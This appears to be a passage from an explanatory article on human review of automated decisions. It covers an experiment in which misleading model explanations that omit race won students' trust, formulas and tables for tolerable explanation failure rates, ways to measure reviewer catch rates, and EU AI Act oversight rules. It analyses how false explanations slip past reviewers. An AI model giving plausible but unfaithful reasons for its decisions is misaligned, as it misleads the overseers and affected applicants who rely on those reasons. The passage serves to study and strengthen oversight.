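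In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two desired facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
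| Explanation with only the two desired facts | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations would pass a test that required 95% agreement. The misleading ones could match the model's decisions without mentioning race because other facts, such as a postcode, can correlate closely with race. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations, but most of those who saw a misleading one trusted the model anyway.

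Each group had only about ten students, and they judged a whole model rather than a single decision, so the figures aren't estimates of c or r. But they suggest that reviewers who see only a plausible explanation will rarely notice that it is false. Six other students could explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. With six people, the true share could be as high as 58%, which is still well below 88%.

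The question a firm asks its reviewers may also affect c. In Arunkumar V's 2026 study, a strong language model judge caught far more bad explanations when asked whether following them would reverse the decision than when asked whether the reasons were correct. A lender could ask its human reviewers the first question, though the study tested only software judges.

### What the reviewer can see

Access to the case file helps a reviewer judge the decision but may not reveal a false explanation. The refused applicant's file shows high debt, missed payments and a short history. An explanation that cites only debt and short history agrees with the file, since both are true of her. To discover that the explanation omits a principal reason, the reviewer has to run the model with only those two problems and see that it estimates her risk at 0.35 and would approve her.

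The table applies the formula to different kinds of review, with T at $3, h at $150 and g at $3,000.

| Review (illustration) | c | r | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Reviewer approves everything | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Reviewer sees only the explanation | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| Reviewer also sees the case file | 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| Reviewer sees the file and can run the model | 0.8 | 0.01 | 5% |

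A reviewer who approves everything has an r of 0 because she would never have corrected a decision anyway. Her review does no good, so it can't justify a looser limit.

A firm can measure c by putting explanations it knows are false into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. It must stop these cases before they reach an applicant. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the true catch rate could be as low as 51% at 95% confidence, and the firm should use the lower figure. To measure r, it can give reviewers decisions it knows are wrong, half with a faithful explanation and half with a false one, and compare how many they correct in each half.

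The firm can also have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's explanation, much as Papenmeier and colleagues did. If reviewers often change a correct decision after reading the explanation, the firm will see the problem in daily work, before the next test. The extra step takes time, so a firm might reserve it for the highest-stakes decisions.

### Nominal and real power to overrule

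Human review protects people only if reviewers can act on the errors they spot. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 26 requires firms using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a firm could formally comply even if its reviewers rarely notice an error.

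Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that requirements for human oversight, including those in the Act, risk turning vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control into law. Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, so the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable without making it safer. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

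Green's demand for evidence fits the formula, because a firm that wants credit for its reviewers has to measure c and r. Until then, it should set c at 0 and use a cautious estimate of r. Setting r at 0 would assume that explanations never mislead anyone, which the experiments do not support.

A low rate of overturned decisions can mean that review is nominal or that the model is good. The firm can find out which by planting wrong decisions among the cases. If reviewers overturn only two out of 50 planted errors, they either can't recognise errors or don't feel free to correct them. It makes sense to check workload first, because someone who reviews 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. IAIS also recommends that overseers be trained, stay independent of the team that developed the model, and work in a culture where they can raise problems and the firm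 acts on them.

Systems from outside vendors are harder to oversee because the vendor may restrict access to the code and training data. IAIS suggests that insurers consider mechanical controls on inputs and outputs and a kill switch that stops the system under conditions set in advance. These controls can prevent some bad decisions, but they don't raise c unless they also check the explanation.

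### Limits for four uses

The table gives limits for four uses, all with T at $3. The figures are all illustrative assumptions, and a firm would have to estimate its own.

| Use (illustration) | Review | Assumptions | Limit | Least the explanation must state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a savings product to advertise | None | h = $30 | 10% | One main reason |
| Flagging an insurance claim for checks | Handler sees the claim file | h = $100, c = 0.5, r = 0.01, g = $2,000 | 4.3% | Every main factor behind the flag |
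| Refusing a loan | None | h = $150 | 2% | All principal reasons |
| Stopping a disability benefit | Caseworker sees only the explanation | h = $1,500, c = 0.1, r = 0.05, g = $20,000 | 0.13% | All the reasons, and what would change the result |

The bank might choose a stricter limit for the advertisement than the formula gives, because customers who learn that one explanation in ten is false have good reason to distrust the bank's other explanations. IAIS accepts that insurers may be unable to tell customers in detail how they detect fraud, but the handler of the insurance claim still needs accurate reasons because she will use them to decide what to investigate.

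Caseworker review tightens the limit for the agency that stops disability benefits from 0.2% to 0.13%. To show that its failure rate is below 0.13%, the agency would have to test about 2,300 explanations without finding a failure. If caseworkers could see the file and run the model, and this raised c to 0.8 and cut r to 0.01, the limit would be 0.6% and about 500 explanations would be enough. If the agency can't pass either test, it should follow Rudin's advice and replace the model with one whose reasons caseworkers can read directly.
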